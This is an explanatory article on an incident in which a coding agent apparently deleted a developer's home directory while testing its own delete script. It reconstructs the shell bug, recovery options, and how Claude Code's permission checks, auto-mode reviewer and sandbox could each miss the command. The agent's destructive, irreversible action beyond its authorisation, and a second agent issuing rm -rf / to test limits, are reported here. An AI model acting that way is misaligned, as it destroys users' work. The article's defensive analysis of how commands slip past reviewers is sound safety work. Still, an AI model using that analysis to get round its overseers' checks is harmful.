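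Developers can now see more easily why a switch happened. In the June format, the marker for a model change listed only the old and new models. By November, it also listed the category of the flag. With that category in the log of Guillemot's session, there would be little need to guess what triggered the classifiers.

On the day Guillemot posted his thread, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* said that developers would not pay for a request refused before any output. Anthropic now charges for such refusals in biology, frontier model development and extraction of reasoning, because its false-alarm rates were lowest in those categories as of September. It does not charge for cybersecurity refusals, where it measured more false alarms. This makes it somewhat more likely that the flags in Guillemot's session were mistakes.

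## How a test of the delete script erased the home directory

After Opus 4.8 wrote its delete script, it tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home directory. The published accounts agree on that but differ on whether the script refused.

### Two versions of the failure

In two short lines, Guillemot says that the model "tried to delete HOME" to prove that the script worked, and that "it didn't work". On a plain reading, Opus 4.8 gave the script the path of the home directory, and the script deleted the directory. Habbe (2026) understood the lines the same way in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, an article for the Swedish business site Dagens PS: the script should have stopped the attempt and did not.

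Tom's Hardware described a test that compared the deletion command's targets with /tmp and the home directory, and its headline attributed the deletion to a variable collision. According to 24 Канал, Opus 4.8 correctly recognised both folders as dangerous to delete, and the deletion happened during the clean-up afterwards. *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 on 凤凰网, gives the fullest account. It reports that the clean-up was meant to remove temporary files the test had created, but ran on a reused variable that still held the path of the home directory. PCWPlus also places the deletion in the clean-up, but doesn't mention a variable.

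凤凰网 probably relies on Tom's Hardware, as the other two do, and it wrongly lists file deletion among the tasks that cause a fallback. But a journalist is unlikely to invent a detail as specific as a variable collision, and Ferreira may well have read about it in Guillemot's screenshots.

Guillemot's wording is also compatible with the clean-up version. If the agent tested the script on HOME and then deleted HOME while tidying up, he might well sum that up in a short post by saying the test "didn't work". The clean-up version is therefore more likely, though the session log could still prove it wrong.

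### A reconstruction of the test

The script below is a reconstruction that fits the clean-up version. Opus 4.8's real test may have looked quite different. `safe-delete` stands for the delete script, and the numbers are only for reference.

```
1  target=$(mktemp -d)
2  touch "$target/junk"
3  ./safe-delete "$target/junk" && echo "ok: deleted junk"
4  for target in /tmp "$HOME"; do
5      ./safe-delete "$target" || echo "ok: refused $target"
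6  done
7  rm -rf "$target"
```

Lines 1 and 2 create a folder with a random name in /tmp and put an empty file in it. Line 3 checks that the delete script can delete that file, and `&&` prints the message only if the script succeeds. Lines 4 to 6 try two paths that the script should refuse to delete, first /tmp itself and then the home directory. The script reports failure when it refuses, and `||` prints the message only in that case. Line 7 is meant to remove the folder from line 1.

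If the user anna runs this, the variable `target` changes as follows:

| Step | Value of `target` | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | /tmp/tmp.k3Xq9LwP2a | Creates the test folder |
| Lines 2 and 3 | /tmp/tmp.k3Xq9LwP2a | The delete script removes the junk file |
| Lines 4 and 5, first time | /tmp | The delete script refuses |
| Lines 4 and 5, second time | /home/anna | The delete script refuses |
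| Line 6 | /home/anna | The loop ends and the value stays |
| Line 7 | /home/anna | `rm` deletes the home directory |

Anna sees three messages, all beginning with "ok". The delete script has passed every check. Line 7 then starts deleting her files. It prints nothing, because `rm` normally produces no output.

The mistake is easy to miss because each part looks right by itself. Line 7 looks correct to a reader who remembers line 1, where `target` was the test folder. Line 4 looks as if it creates a new variable for use inside the loop, as it would in some programming languages. In Rust, for example, the `target` in the loop would be separate from the one in line 1, and line 7 would still refer to the test folder.

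A variable's scope is the part of a program where its name has a given meaning. In a shell script, that is usually the whole script. A loop has no scope of its own, so line 4 overwrites the script's only `target` variable, which keeps its last value after the loop ends. Functions, which are named blocks of commands, also share the script's variables unless their author marks a variable as local.

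A separate program has its own variables, so `safe-delete` cannot change the test's `target` variable, even if it uses one with the same name. The error was in the script that tested `safe-delete`, so the delete script itself could have been correct.

None of the press reports mentions a loop. The test could also have set the variable to /tmp, run one check, then set it to the home directory and run another. Either way, a plain `rm -rf` on that variable afterward would delete the home directory.

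Another tool's agent made a related mistake in July 2026. According to *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state after CLI exit contributed to deletion*, a bug report on Cursor's user forum, a worker started by the coding tool OMP stored the path of its test folder in TMPDIR and deleted the folder when it finished. Because programs generally use TMPDIR to locate temporary files, later commands looked for the deleted folder and failed. The user's whole project folder was gone soon afterwards, though the report only suggests possible causes.

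### Why /tmp survived

In the reconstruction, /tmp survived because it came first in the loop. If the list in line 4 had read `"$HOME" /tmp`, the variable would have held /tmp when the loop ended, and line 7 would have run `rm -rf /tmp`. An ordinary user can't remove /tmp itself but can delete their own files in it. The command would have deleted the junk Guillemot had complained about and left his home directory untouched, though it might also have deleted files his running agents needed.

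The press reports mention /tmp before the home directory, which matches this order. This is weak evidence, because a journalist could have listed the folders either way.

Guillemot's version needs a different fault, one that made the delete script accept a path it was written to refuse. That could happen quite easily. This invented example has a check that prints a refusal but doesn't stop the script:

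```
case "$1" in
    /tmp/*) ;;
    *) echo "refusing $1" ;;
esac
rm -rf "$1"
```

Here `$1` is the path the user gives the script. If the path is /tmp/agents/7, the check does nothing and the last line deletes the folder, as intended. If it is /home/anna, the script prints "refusing /home/anna" and then deletes it anyway, because the author forgot to add `exit 1`, the command that ends a script and reports failure.

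This fault would also have deleted Guillemot's files in /tmp if the test had tried that folder. They survived, so the test must have either skipped /tmp or started with the home directory and never reached /tmp. Guillemot mentions only HOME as a target, so either is possible.

A reversed check would explain both outcomes, but Opus 4.8 would probably have found that error before it tried anything dangerous. A script that refused everything in /tmp and deleted everything else would fit Guillemot's remark that /tmp was "the one thing the delete script was not able to delete". But it would also fail the most obvious first test, which is deleting a junk file in /tmp.

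The survival of /tmp is therefore compatible with both versions. It shows only that no `rm -rf` ran on the whole of /tmp.

### Precautions against empty variables

Shell scripts wiped disks long before coding agents existed, often because a variable was empty. The best-known case involved Steam, Valve's program for buying and playing games. Its start-up script for Linux worked out which folder it was in and stored the path in a variable called STEAMROOT. If the script failed to enter that folder, the variable stayed empty. A later line, under a comment that read "Scary!", was:

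```
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The asterisk stands for everything in the folder, so with a normal path the line emptied Steam's folder. With an empty variable, it became `rm -rf /*`, which tells the computer to delete everything on the machine. In January 2015, a user who had moved the Steam folder and put a symbolic link in its place reported losing every file the account had permission to delete, including those on an external drive.

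RodHat's *The variable was empty and rm took the slash with it* (2026) describes almost the same accident at a company. Someone had renamed a variable in a settings file, and an old clean-up script still used the previous name. The damage was small because the script ran under an account that owned very few files.

Two standard defences against this kind of accident would not have stopped line 7 of the reconstruction, because `target` was set and held a valid path. The shell option `set -u` stops a script when it uses an unset variable. RodHat points out that it misses a variable set to empty text, which is what happened with Steam. Writing `${target:?}` instead of `$target` catches both.

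GNU `rm`, the version on most Linux systems, also blocks deletion of the root directory, but only when the path is `/` itself. This did not protect RodHat because the shell had already turned `/*` into a list of ordinary folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`. It would not have protected Guillemot either, since a home directory is an ordinary folder.

Another common option, `set -e`, stops a script when a command fails. In the reconstruction, the only failures are the two refusals. Both are expected, and the test handles them with `||`, so `set -e` does not stop the script.

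A more careful clean-up could even have made matters worse. KBY Technologies' *macOS Bash set -e and trap EXIT* (2026) recommends the shell's `trap` command, which can run a clean-up however the script ends. It is good advice, but the result depends on the quotation marks. Suppose the author adds one of these lines directly after line 1:

```
trap 'rm -rf "$target"' EXIT
trap "rm -rf '$target'" EXIT
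```

With single outer quotes, the shell looks up `target` when the script ends and finds /home/anna, whereas with double outer quotes it stores the path of the test folder immediately. The single-quoted form would delete the home directory even if the script crashed right after the last check, before reaching line 7.

The limited account that saved RodHat would not have helped here, because Guillemot's agent presumably ran under his own account, which owns his home directory. Once the shell had reached line 7, only a barrier outside the script could have stopped the deletion.

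### What would have helped

A different variable name for the test folder's path would have prevented the deletion of the home directory. If line 1 had stored the path in `workdir` and line 7 had deleted `$workdir`, the loop could have changed `target` without affecting which folder was deleted. Adding `readonly workdir` would also have made the shell report an error if anything tried to change the value.

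The random name from `mktemp` is useful too. systemd's documentation warns against guessable names in /tmp because all programs on a machine share the folder. A test that always used /tmp/test could delete another program's folder of that name.

Local scope would have had the same effect while keeping the name. The author could have put the loop in a function:

```
check_refusals() {
    local target
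    for target in /tmp "$HOME"; do
        ./safe-delete "$target" || echo "ok: refused $target"
    done
}
```

The word `local` gives the function its own `target`. When the function ends, the outer `target` still holds the path of the test folder. Putting the loop in round brackets also works, because the shell then runs it in a copy of itself and discards any changes to variables.

The most obvious remedy was to use the new delete script for the clean-up, since Opus 4.8 had written it to delete things in /tmp safely. If line 7 had been `./safe-delete "$target"`, the script would have rejected /home/anna, as it had a moment earlier, and the test folder would have stayed in /tmp. The test would then have relied on the tool it was testing, but even a faulty delete script would hardly have been more dangerous than plain `rm`, which accepts almost any path.

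RodHat's company added a simpler check to its script. Before deleting anything, the script confirms that the path starts with the expected folder and is at least three levels deep. The path /home/anna would have failed both conditions. The depth rule would also have rejected the test folder, which is only two levels deep, so a test like this one would have to drop that rule and check only the start of the path.

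A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. RodHat suggests putting `echo` in front of the command, which makes the shell print it instead of running it. With `echo rm -rf "$target"` as line 7, the script would have printed `rm -rf /home/anna`. This takes less than a second, but a developer who would naturally do a dry run of a delete script would be less likely to do one for the line that cleans up after the test.

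The last precaution is a false HOME, which means setting the variable to a disposable folder for the length of the test. If the reconstruction is saved as test.sh, anna can run:

```
mkdir /var/tmp/fake-home
HOME=/var/tmp/fake-home sh test.sh
```

The changed value applies only to test.sh and the programs it starts. The loop now ends on /var/tmp/fake-home, and line 7 deletes an empty folder. The false home has to be outside /tmp because the delete script is supposed to accept paths inside /tmp. With a false home there, a correct script would appear to fail the test.

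There is a trap here as well. This command looks as if it deletes the false home:

```
HOME=/var/tmp/fake-home rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The command deletes the real home directory, because the shell replaces `$HOME` with its old value before the new value takes effect. OpenAI traced several deletions by its own agent, Codex, to failed attempts to change HOME, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). It is safer to start the whole test as a separate program, as in the earlier example, and never to write a deletion command that mentions HOME.

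Which precautions would have saved Guillemot's files depends on which version of the failure is true.

| Precaution | If the clean-up reused the variable | If the delete script failed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| `set -u` or `${target:?}` | No help | No help |
| `rm`'s protection of the root directory | No help | No help |
| Separate name or local scope | Prevents the loss | No help |
| Clean-up through the delete script | Prevents the loss | No help |
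| Dry run | Reveals the error if it covers the clean-up | Reveals the error if it covers the delete script |
| False HOME | Limits the loss to a disposable folder | Limits the loss to a disposable folder |

### How to test a refusal safely

The false HOME works in both cases because it removes the underlying fault of testing the script on something valuable. A test of whether a script refuses to delete a directory should do no harm if the script deletes it anyway. Developers run such a test because they don't yet know whether the protection works, but running it on the real home directory is safe only if the script is already correct.

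If the clean-up version is true, the delete script correctly refused to delete the home directory, but the directory was still lost because its path was in a variable when the next deletion ran. A script that contains `rm -rf` should therefore not handle the path of anything valuable, even to check that another program would leave it alone.

At least one other model has tested a safeguard this way. *An AI Agent Issued rm -rf / to Test Its Own Safety Limits*, a short article that doesn't identify the developer, describes an agent that was helping to build a list of permitted commands. The agent issued a real `rm -rf /` to check that the list would block dangerous commands, and the list blocked it. The developer had planned to add an operating-system sandbox next, and did so immediately afterwards. If the list had failed, GNU `rm` would probably still have stopped the deletion, but `/` is the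 only path it protects, so Guillemot's home directory had no such second defence.

*The Fix Had A Bug Too*, a post on a small blog about coding with Claude, gives an example of a safer method. Its author had a script that archived and removed old versions of small web projects, and tested it on made-up files in /tmp before using it on real ones. In under ten seconds, the test showed that clearing a project called `tetris` would also have removed `tetris-3d`, and no real work was lost.

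A similar test for Guillemot's delete script could look like this:

```
lab=$(mktemp -d /var/tmp/lab.XXXXXX)
mkdir "$lab/tmp" "$lab/home"
touch "$lab/home/keep"
ALLOWED="$lab/tmp" ./safe-delete "$lab/home"
[ -e "$lab/home/keep" ] && echo "ok: home survived"
```

The first three lines build a small imitation of the machine, with its own `tmp`, its own `home` and a file called `keep`. The fourth runs the delete script on the imitation home. For this to work, the script has to read the permitted folder from a setting, here called ALLOWED, which would normally be /tmp. The last line checks whether `keep` still exists. This is better than relying on the script's messages, because a script missing the `exit 1` would print a refusal and delete the file anyway.

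The new setting adds a risk, because anyone who set ALLOWED to `/` would switch off the protection. The test also doesn't check the real paths. For example, Anna's home directory might be a symbolic link to a folder on another disk, and the imitation would miss any problem this caused.

The author could test the real paths safely by moving the decision about whether to delete into a separate program, say `may-delete`, that returns yes or no and contains no deletion command. Running `may-delete "$HOME"` on the real home directory would be harmless even if the result were wrong. Adding an option such as `--check` to the delete script itself would be less safe, because if the script ignored the option, it would delete the folder. The imitation would still be needed to check that the delete script deletes only when the result is yes.

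## Why no permission check stopped the command

Guillemot doesn't say in his thread which permission mode he was using, whether an operating-system sandbox was on, or whether he approved the command that deleted his files. If he was using Claude Code, as seems likely, several checks could have stopped the command, but Anthropic's documentation shows how it could have passed each one. The safety classifiers that changed the model are a separate system that checks for misuse, not accidents.

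### Which permission mode he may have used

A permission mode sets which actions an agent can take without asking. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows the user most commands that could change something and waits for approval. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the commands instead. In `bypassPermissions` mode, nearly everything runs immediately. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code manual, recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

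The default permission mode changed during the weeks when the deletion must have happened. On 14 August, auto mode replaced Manual mode as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had introduced auto mode as a research preview that developers had to switch on. Anyone who had already chosen a different default could keep it, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

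Guillemot's account fits auto mode or bypass mode better than Manual mode, because he describes the agent deciding and acting without asking him. OpenAI found that similar deletions by Codex happened mostly in its full-access mode, with both the sandbox and automatic review off, according to a statement Willison quoted in July. This is weak evidence for bypass mode. Manual mode is still possible, since a busy user can approve a command and forget doing so.

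### What a check can learn from the text

Most of the checks examine a command's text before the shell runs it, so what they can detect depends on how the agent submits the command. In the seven-line test reconstructed earlier, line 7, `rm -rf "$target"`, deletes the home directory. A check can examine that line if the agent submits all seven lines as one command, but if the agent saves them as test.sh and runs `sh test.sh`, the command's text doesn't include the deletion.

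Even when line 7 is visible, it doesn't name the folder, so a check has to work through the script in advance and keep track of every change to `target`. This is feasible for seven lines. It is impossible from the text alone if the value comes from outside the script, as here:

```
target=$(cat last-folder.txt)
rm -rf "$target"
```

These lines look the same whether the file contains /tmp/agents/7 or /home/anna. So a check that reads only the text must either block every command whose target it can't determine, which interrupts a lot of harmless work, or let some dangerous commands through.

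### Rules and hooks

Users can write rules that allow a command, block it or make Claude Code ask first. Claude Code applies blocking rules first, and Anthropic notes that they hold even in bypass mode. A rule blocking `Bash(rm *)` would have stopped the pasted version of the test, because Claude Code also looks for `rm` inside loops and chains of commands, but it would not have stopped `sh test.sh`. Anthropic warns that a rule matches only the usual way of writing a command and misses the same program started by its full path or inside `sh -c`. The rule would also have kept the agent from deleting its own temporary files with `rm`, which was the purpose of the job.

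Rules that allow commands can further weaken permission checks. In June 2026, 43% of active terminal users had a rule that approved an interpreter such as Python, and therefore any script it ran. Another 5% allowed every shell command. Auto mode ignores these broad rules.

A hook is a program, written by the user, that Claude Code runs before an action. It receives the full command and can refuse it. For example, a hook could refuse any `rm -rf` followed by a dollar sign, or search a script for `rm` before letting it run. Hooks are more flexible than rules, but both require someone to anticipate the accident and write a defence against it. Guillemot does not mention using any hooks.

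### The built-in check on home directories

Claude Code has a check designed for almost exactly this accident, and it needs no setup. It looks for `rm` and `rmdir` commands aimed at what Anthropic calls critical paths, including the root directory, the home directory and the agent's working folder. No allow rule or hook can approve such a command. In manual and bypass modes, Claude Code asks the user. In auto mode, according to the earlier version of the manual, it passed the command to the reviewing model.

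If Opus 4.8 had issued `rm -rf /home/anna` directly, even bypass mode would have prompted for permission first. This check also detects such a command inside another one, as in `echo "$(rm -rf ~)"`, and flags `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, the pattern behind the Steam accident.

The earlier manual's list does not include a plain `rm -rf "$target"`, though the check does flag a slash directly after a variable, as in `rm -rf "$target"/`. In Guillemot's own account, the agent ran the delete script on HOME. The check would have missed that too, because it covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, and `./safe-delete "$HOME"` contains neither.

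### What auto mode would have seen

The reviewing model in auto mode reads the user's messages, the agent's commands and file edits, and any standing instructions for the project. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the output of commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons. An agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and an attacker could plant instructions in a web page or file.

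Saving the test as test.sh would not have hidden it from this reviewer, which is supposed to judge what a script does if the agent wrote the script and then runs it. Its instructions also require it to block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. By mid-July it also had a rule to block `rm -rf "$VAR"` if nothing in the conversation it receives gives the variable a value.

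In the reconstruction, though, line 1 does set `target` to a new folder in /tmp. A reviewer that overlooks the change in line 4 will consider line 7 harmless, the same mistake the script's author made. The review's design makes this more likely. As Anthropic first described it, the model gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, then reasons carefully only about the commands it flagged. Following a variable through a loop takes some reasoning, which the model skips for any command that passes the quick stage.

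The reviewer also has to decide what the user has authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. Guillemot had asked for a tool that deletes folders, so the reviewer could easily have treated a deletion during a test of the tool as part of the task.

An instruction such as "Never delete anything outside /tmp" might have helped. Anthropic tells users that if they set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", the reviewer blocks matching actions until they lift it. Such a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, so a rule written outside the conversation is safer.

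### The operating-system sandbox

Unlike the permission checks, the sandbox is enforced by the operating system while a command runs. By then the shell has replaced every variable with its value. When line 7 tries to delete /home/anna/notes.txt, the system checks that exact path and blocks the deletion if the path is outside the permitted folders, however it got into the command.

By default, a sandboxed command can write only to a temporary folder and the working folder, which is normally the one where the user started Claude Code. If anna starts it in /home/anna/project, line 7 can delete the project but not the rest of her home directory. If she starts it in /home/anna, her home directory is the working folder, so the sandbox lets line 7 delete all of it. This is an easy mistake because a new terminal window usually opens in the home directory. Guillemot's task concerned the whole machine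 rather than one project, so he could well have started there.

The sandbox is off by default, and Anthropic documents two ways a command can run outside it even when the user has turned it on. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The retry needs no approval in bypass mode, though a stricter setting prevents it. If Linux lacks a package that the sandbox needs, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop instead.

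The deletion shows that no sandbox was protecting most of Guillemot's home directory when the command ran. He had most likely never turned the sandbox on. It would also have interfered with his task, since a sandboxed command can't delete old files elsewhere in /tmp.

| Check | On by default in August 2026? | What it examines | Effect on line 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Until 14 August on most personal plans | The user reads the command before it runs | Stops it only if the user spots the error |
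| Rule refusing `rm` | No | Command text | Stops the pasted test, misses test.sh |
| Hook | No | Full command, plus anything its author makes it read | Depends on the hook |
| Home directory check | Yes | Text of `rm` and `rmdir` commands | Probably misses it |
| Auto mode | From 14 August on Pro, Max and Team | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Stops it if the reviewer follows the variable |
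| Operating-system sandbox | No | Each file operation as it happens | Saves files outside the working folder |

### How often people and auto mode miss a dangerous command

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic published most of its figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result.

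A controlled experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It hired 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In 110 cases, both the tester and auto mode let the command through.

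The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than Guillemot would have been. The 89% is also probably too high for a case like his, because the experiment used obviously dangerous commands, while `rm -rf "$target"` looks like routine tidying.

An earlier test is closer to his situation. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and auto mode missed about nine of them (17%). With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Sonnet 4.6 was the reviewer in both tests, and Sonnet 5 has since replaced it.

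Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test for auto mode. The safety organisation Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and auto mode missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved auto mode in response, it missed 7%.

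The sandbox's auto-allow setting lets most sandboxed commands run without a permission prompt, because the operating system limits the damage they can do. Commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical path still need approval.

### Separate accounts, containers and virtual machines

Stronger barriers put the whole agent somewhere else, including the parts of Claude Code that the built-in sandbox doesn't cover. The simplest is a separate user account. Anna could create one called `agent`, install Claude Code there and start it with:

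```
sudo adduser agent
sudo -iu agent claude
```

HOME is now /home/agent, so line 7 deletes that folder. Even a command that named /home/anna directly would fail, because Linux doesn't let one ordinary user delete another's files without permission. But anna and the agent now own different files. If both work on one project, she has to set up shared permissions, and the agent can then delete that project's files.

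A container has its own files and can access only the folders of the real machine that the user connects to it. It would also have come close to meeting Guillemot's original request, because each container has its own /tmp, which normally disappears when the user deletes the container, although junk can still pile up there until then.

A virtual machine provides more isolation than a container because it runs its own complete operating system. The extra isolation matters more against an attacker than against an accidental `rm`, which a container stops just as well.

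Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates how much effort each option takes to set up, except the separate account. It also includes another option, the sandbox runtime, which applies the built-in sandbox's restrictions to the entire Claude Code program.

| Barrier | What line 7 could still delete | Effort to set up | Main inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | The working folder and a temporary folder | Minimal on macOS, low on Linux | Docker and some network tools fail inside it |
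| Sandbox runtime | Any folder the user has made writable | Low | Still a test version; the user must list folders and network addresses |
| Separate account | The agent's home directory | Low | Shared projects need extra permissions |
| Container | Its own files and connected folders | Medium or higher | Needs Docker or similar, and tools installed again inside |
| Virtual machine | Its own files and shared folders | High | Takes memory and disk space from the real machine |

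A separate account would probably have suited Guillemot best. It takes a few minutes to set up and would have saved everything except the agent's own work. No barrier in the table protects the files the agent is working on, so backups are still necessary.

### Changes since August

Anthropic has since tightened the check on home directories. In auto mode, a deletion that the check recognises no longer goes to the reviewing model by default. Instead, the terminal shows the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers. The check also reads scripts passed directly to a shell, as in `bash -c 'rm -rf ~'`, and stops some commands it can't fully interpret. Whether Guillemot's case prompted any of these changes is unknown.

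The new rules would stop a direct `rm -rf /home/anna` in auto mode unless someone approved it. They would probably not stop `sh test.sh`, because the script is in a separate file. Anthropic now warns in its manual that the check can miss commands and doesn't replace a sandbox. The check now covers some variables that a script fills from a command that prints a folder's path, so it would flag line 7 of the pasted test if `mktemp -d` counts as such a command.

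Other changes give agents more freedom. Auto mode is now the default on every plan for terminal and VS Code editor sessions. The `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` setting lets users turn off the home directory prompt in bypass mode. The sandbox is still off by default.

### Whose job it is to isolate the agent

After a similar deletion in September 2026, many people blamed the developer. The summary of an article by Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, calls the deletion "a classic case of FAFO", slang for bringing trouble on oneself, and adds that Reddit users agreed. TechRadar's headline, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, expresses the same view.

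Behind the mockery is a reasonable argument that users should protect their own files, since only they know which ones are irreplaceable and the tools to protect them are mostly free. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and anyone who turns on bypass mode must first accept responsibility for what the agent does. Anthropic's manual recommends running unattended work in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

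Other users blame the companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, lifeof_jer attributed an agent's deletion of a company's database to "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". Anthropic's own research partly supports this view. It found that users approve 97% of prompts and catch about one dangerous command in seven, so the company can't expect their attention to prevent accidents. Anthropic drew the same conclusion when it made auto mode the default. Hightower (2026), who writes about software for AI agents, said that "the safety load moved" to the automated reviewer, but most teams had not adapted the rest of their set-up.

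Turning the sandbox on by default is the obvious remedy, but the sandbox doesn't run on Windows without a Linux layer. Docker doesn't work inside it, many database tools can't connect, and on macOS Git can't connect over SSH, a common way to send code to a server. If the sandbox broke ordinary work every day, many users would switch it off and might not turn it on again.

A narrower default could avoid most of that. Claude Code could place its own version of `rm` where the agent's shell finds it first. That program would receive the path after the shell had filled in the variable, so it could detect /home/anna and refuse to delete it, whether the command came from a pasted test or from test.sh. An agent could still delete files with Python or by calling the real `rm` by its full path, but an accidental `rm -rf "$target"` would fail. Almost nobody wants an agent to delete their entire home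 directory, so the refusal would rarely block a deletion the user wanted.

In this accident, the case against Anthropic is stronger than the case against Guillemot. Anthropic had already accepted that Claude Code should guard the home directory, even in bypass mode, but its guard checked the command before the path was known. Guillemot's share of the blame depends on which permission mode he was using, which he hasn't disclosed. If he was in bypass mode, he had accepted a warning about this kind of risk. If his session simply started in auto mode after 14 August, he was using the product as Anthropic had set it up.

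## What was lost and how files were recovered

According to Tom's Hardware, the deletion freed 700 GB and destroyed a week's work. The lost work matters more than the amount of data deleted, because a developer can download or rebuild much of the data on a working disk.

Suppose anna has a project with 20 MB of source code, 1 GB of downloaded libraries and 15 GB of compiled files. If she deletes the folder, she loses 16 GB but has to rewrite at most 20 MB. Agents make this difference larger because developers often give each one its own worktree. *Introducing mr-boxington* (2026), which presents a tool for sharing compiled code between projects, notes that every worktree adds another copy of the compiled files. With six worktrees, anna would have 90 GB of compiled files, even if she had written no new code.

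VKrishna04, in *dev-prune*, calls such folders the largest and least valuable on most developers' machines. Projects usually include a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every library, so a single command can download them all again. But VKrishna04 was promoting a clean-up tool, and some files that look disposable are hard to replace. *reap*, a similar tool, found 33.8 GB of deletable files on one machine but classed only 4.13 GB as "safe". The rest would have taken time to rebuild or could not be replaced.

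The recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet takes up less than 300 bytes but can be worth more than all of this, because losing it can mean losing the money. Guillemot works in blockchain software, but he doesn't mention losing any keys.

Guillemot didn't say in his thread how much he recovered. He also didn't mention the week's work separately, so the recovered files may include some or all of it.

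### What `rm` does to the data on a disk

A folder on Linux is a list of file names, each with the number of an inode. The inode records the file's size, its owner and which blocks of the disk hold its contents. When a user runs `rm notes.txt`, Linux removes the name and marks the inode and the blocks as free. The contents stay on the disk until Linux writes other data over them.

On ext4, the most common Linux file system, deletion also clears the list of blocks in the inode. The recovery tool ext4magic gets around this by looking for older copies of the inode in the journal, a log that ext4 keeps to repair itself after a crash. The journal is small and ext4 constantly overwrites it, so those copies don't last long.

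If the journal doesn't help, a tool can search the raw disk. Photographs are fairly easy to find because they begin with a recognisable sequence of bytes. Source code has no such marker, but Anna could search for a function name she remembers, such as `parse_invoice`. Many editors write a new copy at every save, so she might find several old versions of the same file and have to work out which is the latest.

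Continuing to use the machine reduces the chance of recovery, because a browser storing images, a program writing its log, or even installing a recovery tool can overwrite the blocks that anna needs.

On an SSD, a deleted file's contents can disappear even if nothing overwrites them. An SSD must erase flash memory before reusing it, so the operating system sends a TRIM command identifying the blocks that are free to erase. After that, most SSDs return only zeros for those blocks, and ordinary recovery tools find nothing. Some systems send TRIM immediately after each deletion, while others send it once a week, which leaves a few days for recovery.

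Recovery results vary widely. Georges (2021), writing for the security company Synacktiv, described recovering some critical data from an SSD after one `rm -rf` command deleted two million files and two years of work. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who had lost about 240 GB tried four recovery tools, and all failed. Guillemot doesn't say what kind of disk he had or how soon he stopped using it.

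The usual advice is to stop all writing to the disk at once, but turning the machine off can destroy other copies. If /tmp is in memory, a restart empties it. Linux also keeps a deleted file's contents for as long as a running program has the file open. If process 4312 has anna's database open as its file number 5, she can still rescue it to an external disk:

```
cp /proc/4312/fd/5 /mnt/usb/rescued.db
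```

She should therefore copy whatever is in /tmp or open in a program to another disk before shutting down. Any search for lost files should use a copy of the damaged disk.

### The copies that survived

Guillemot wrote that many of his files were on the code-hosting site GitHub and that the rest existed in "git, nix, file system, session logs, /tmp/, worktrees, etc."

GitHub was the easiest source because the agent's command could not reach it. Git, which records a project's history, downloads every saved version when someone copies a project, so one command per project would have restored everything Guillemot had uploaded. GitHub would not have had work he had saved only on his own machine.

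Git also keeps that history on the developer's machine, usually in a folder called `.git` inside the project. The command would have deleted any `.git` folder in the home directory, but copies elsewhere would have survived, for example if an agent had downloaded a project into /tmp. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* shows how `git fsck --full` finds saved versions that no longer belong to any branch. Fragments of a deleted `.git` folder can also be useful, because Git names each stored object after a hash, a kind of fingerprint of its contents. A recovery program can recalculate the hash to check that it has restored an object exactly.

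A worktree holds a project's current files, including changes not yet saved in Git. It relies on the history stored with the main copy, according to Git's documentation. If a user had a worktree in /tmp/fix-login and lost the main copy in their home directory, they would still have the files but not the history. They could download the project and its history from GitHub, then copy the newer files into it.

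Nix, a system for building and installing software, keeps its packages in /nix/store, outside the home directory. It also copies a project's source code there before building it, according to *Nix Store and Derivations*. Only Nix's background program can write to the store, so an agent running under Guillemot's account could not have deleted those copies with `rm`. According to Nix's *Store Object*, objects in the store never change after Nix creates them. Each copy therefore contains the code as it was when Nix copied it, without later changes.

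The session logs probably covered the most recent work best. Anthropic says Claude Code writes everything that passes through its tools, including file contents and command output, to a plain text file and keeps it for 30 days by default. If an agent read one of anna's files on Monday and edited it on Tuesday, a program could take Monday's text from the log and apply Tuesday's edits. The rebuilt file would lack any changes she had made by hand since Monday and any part the agent had not read.

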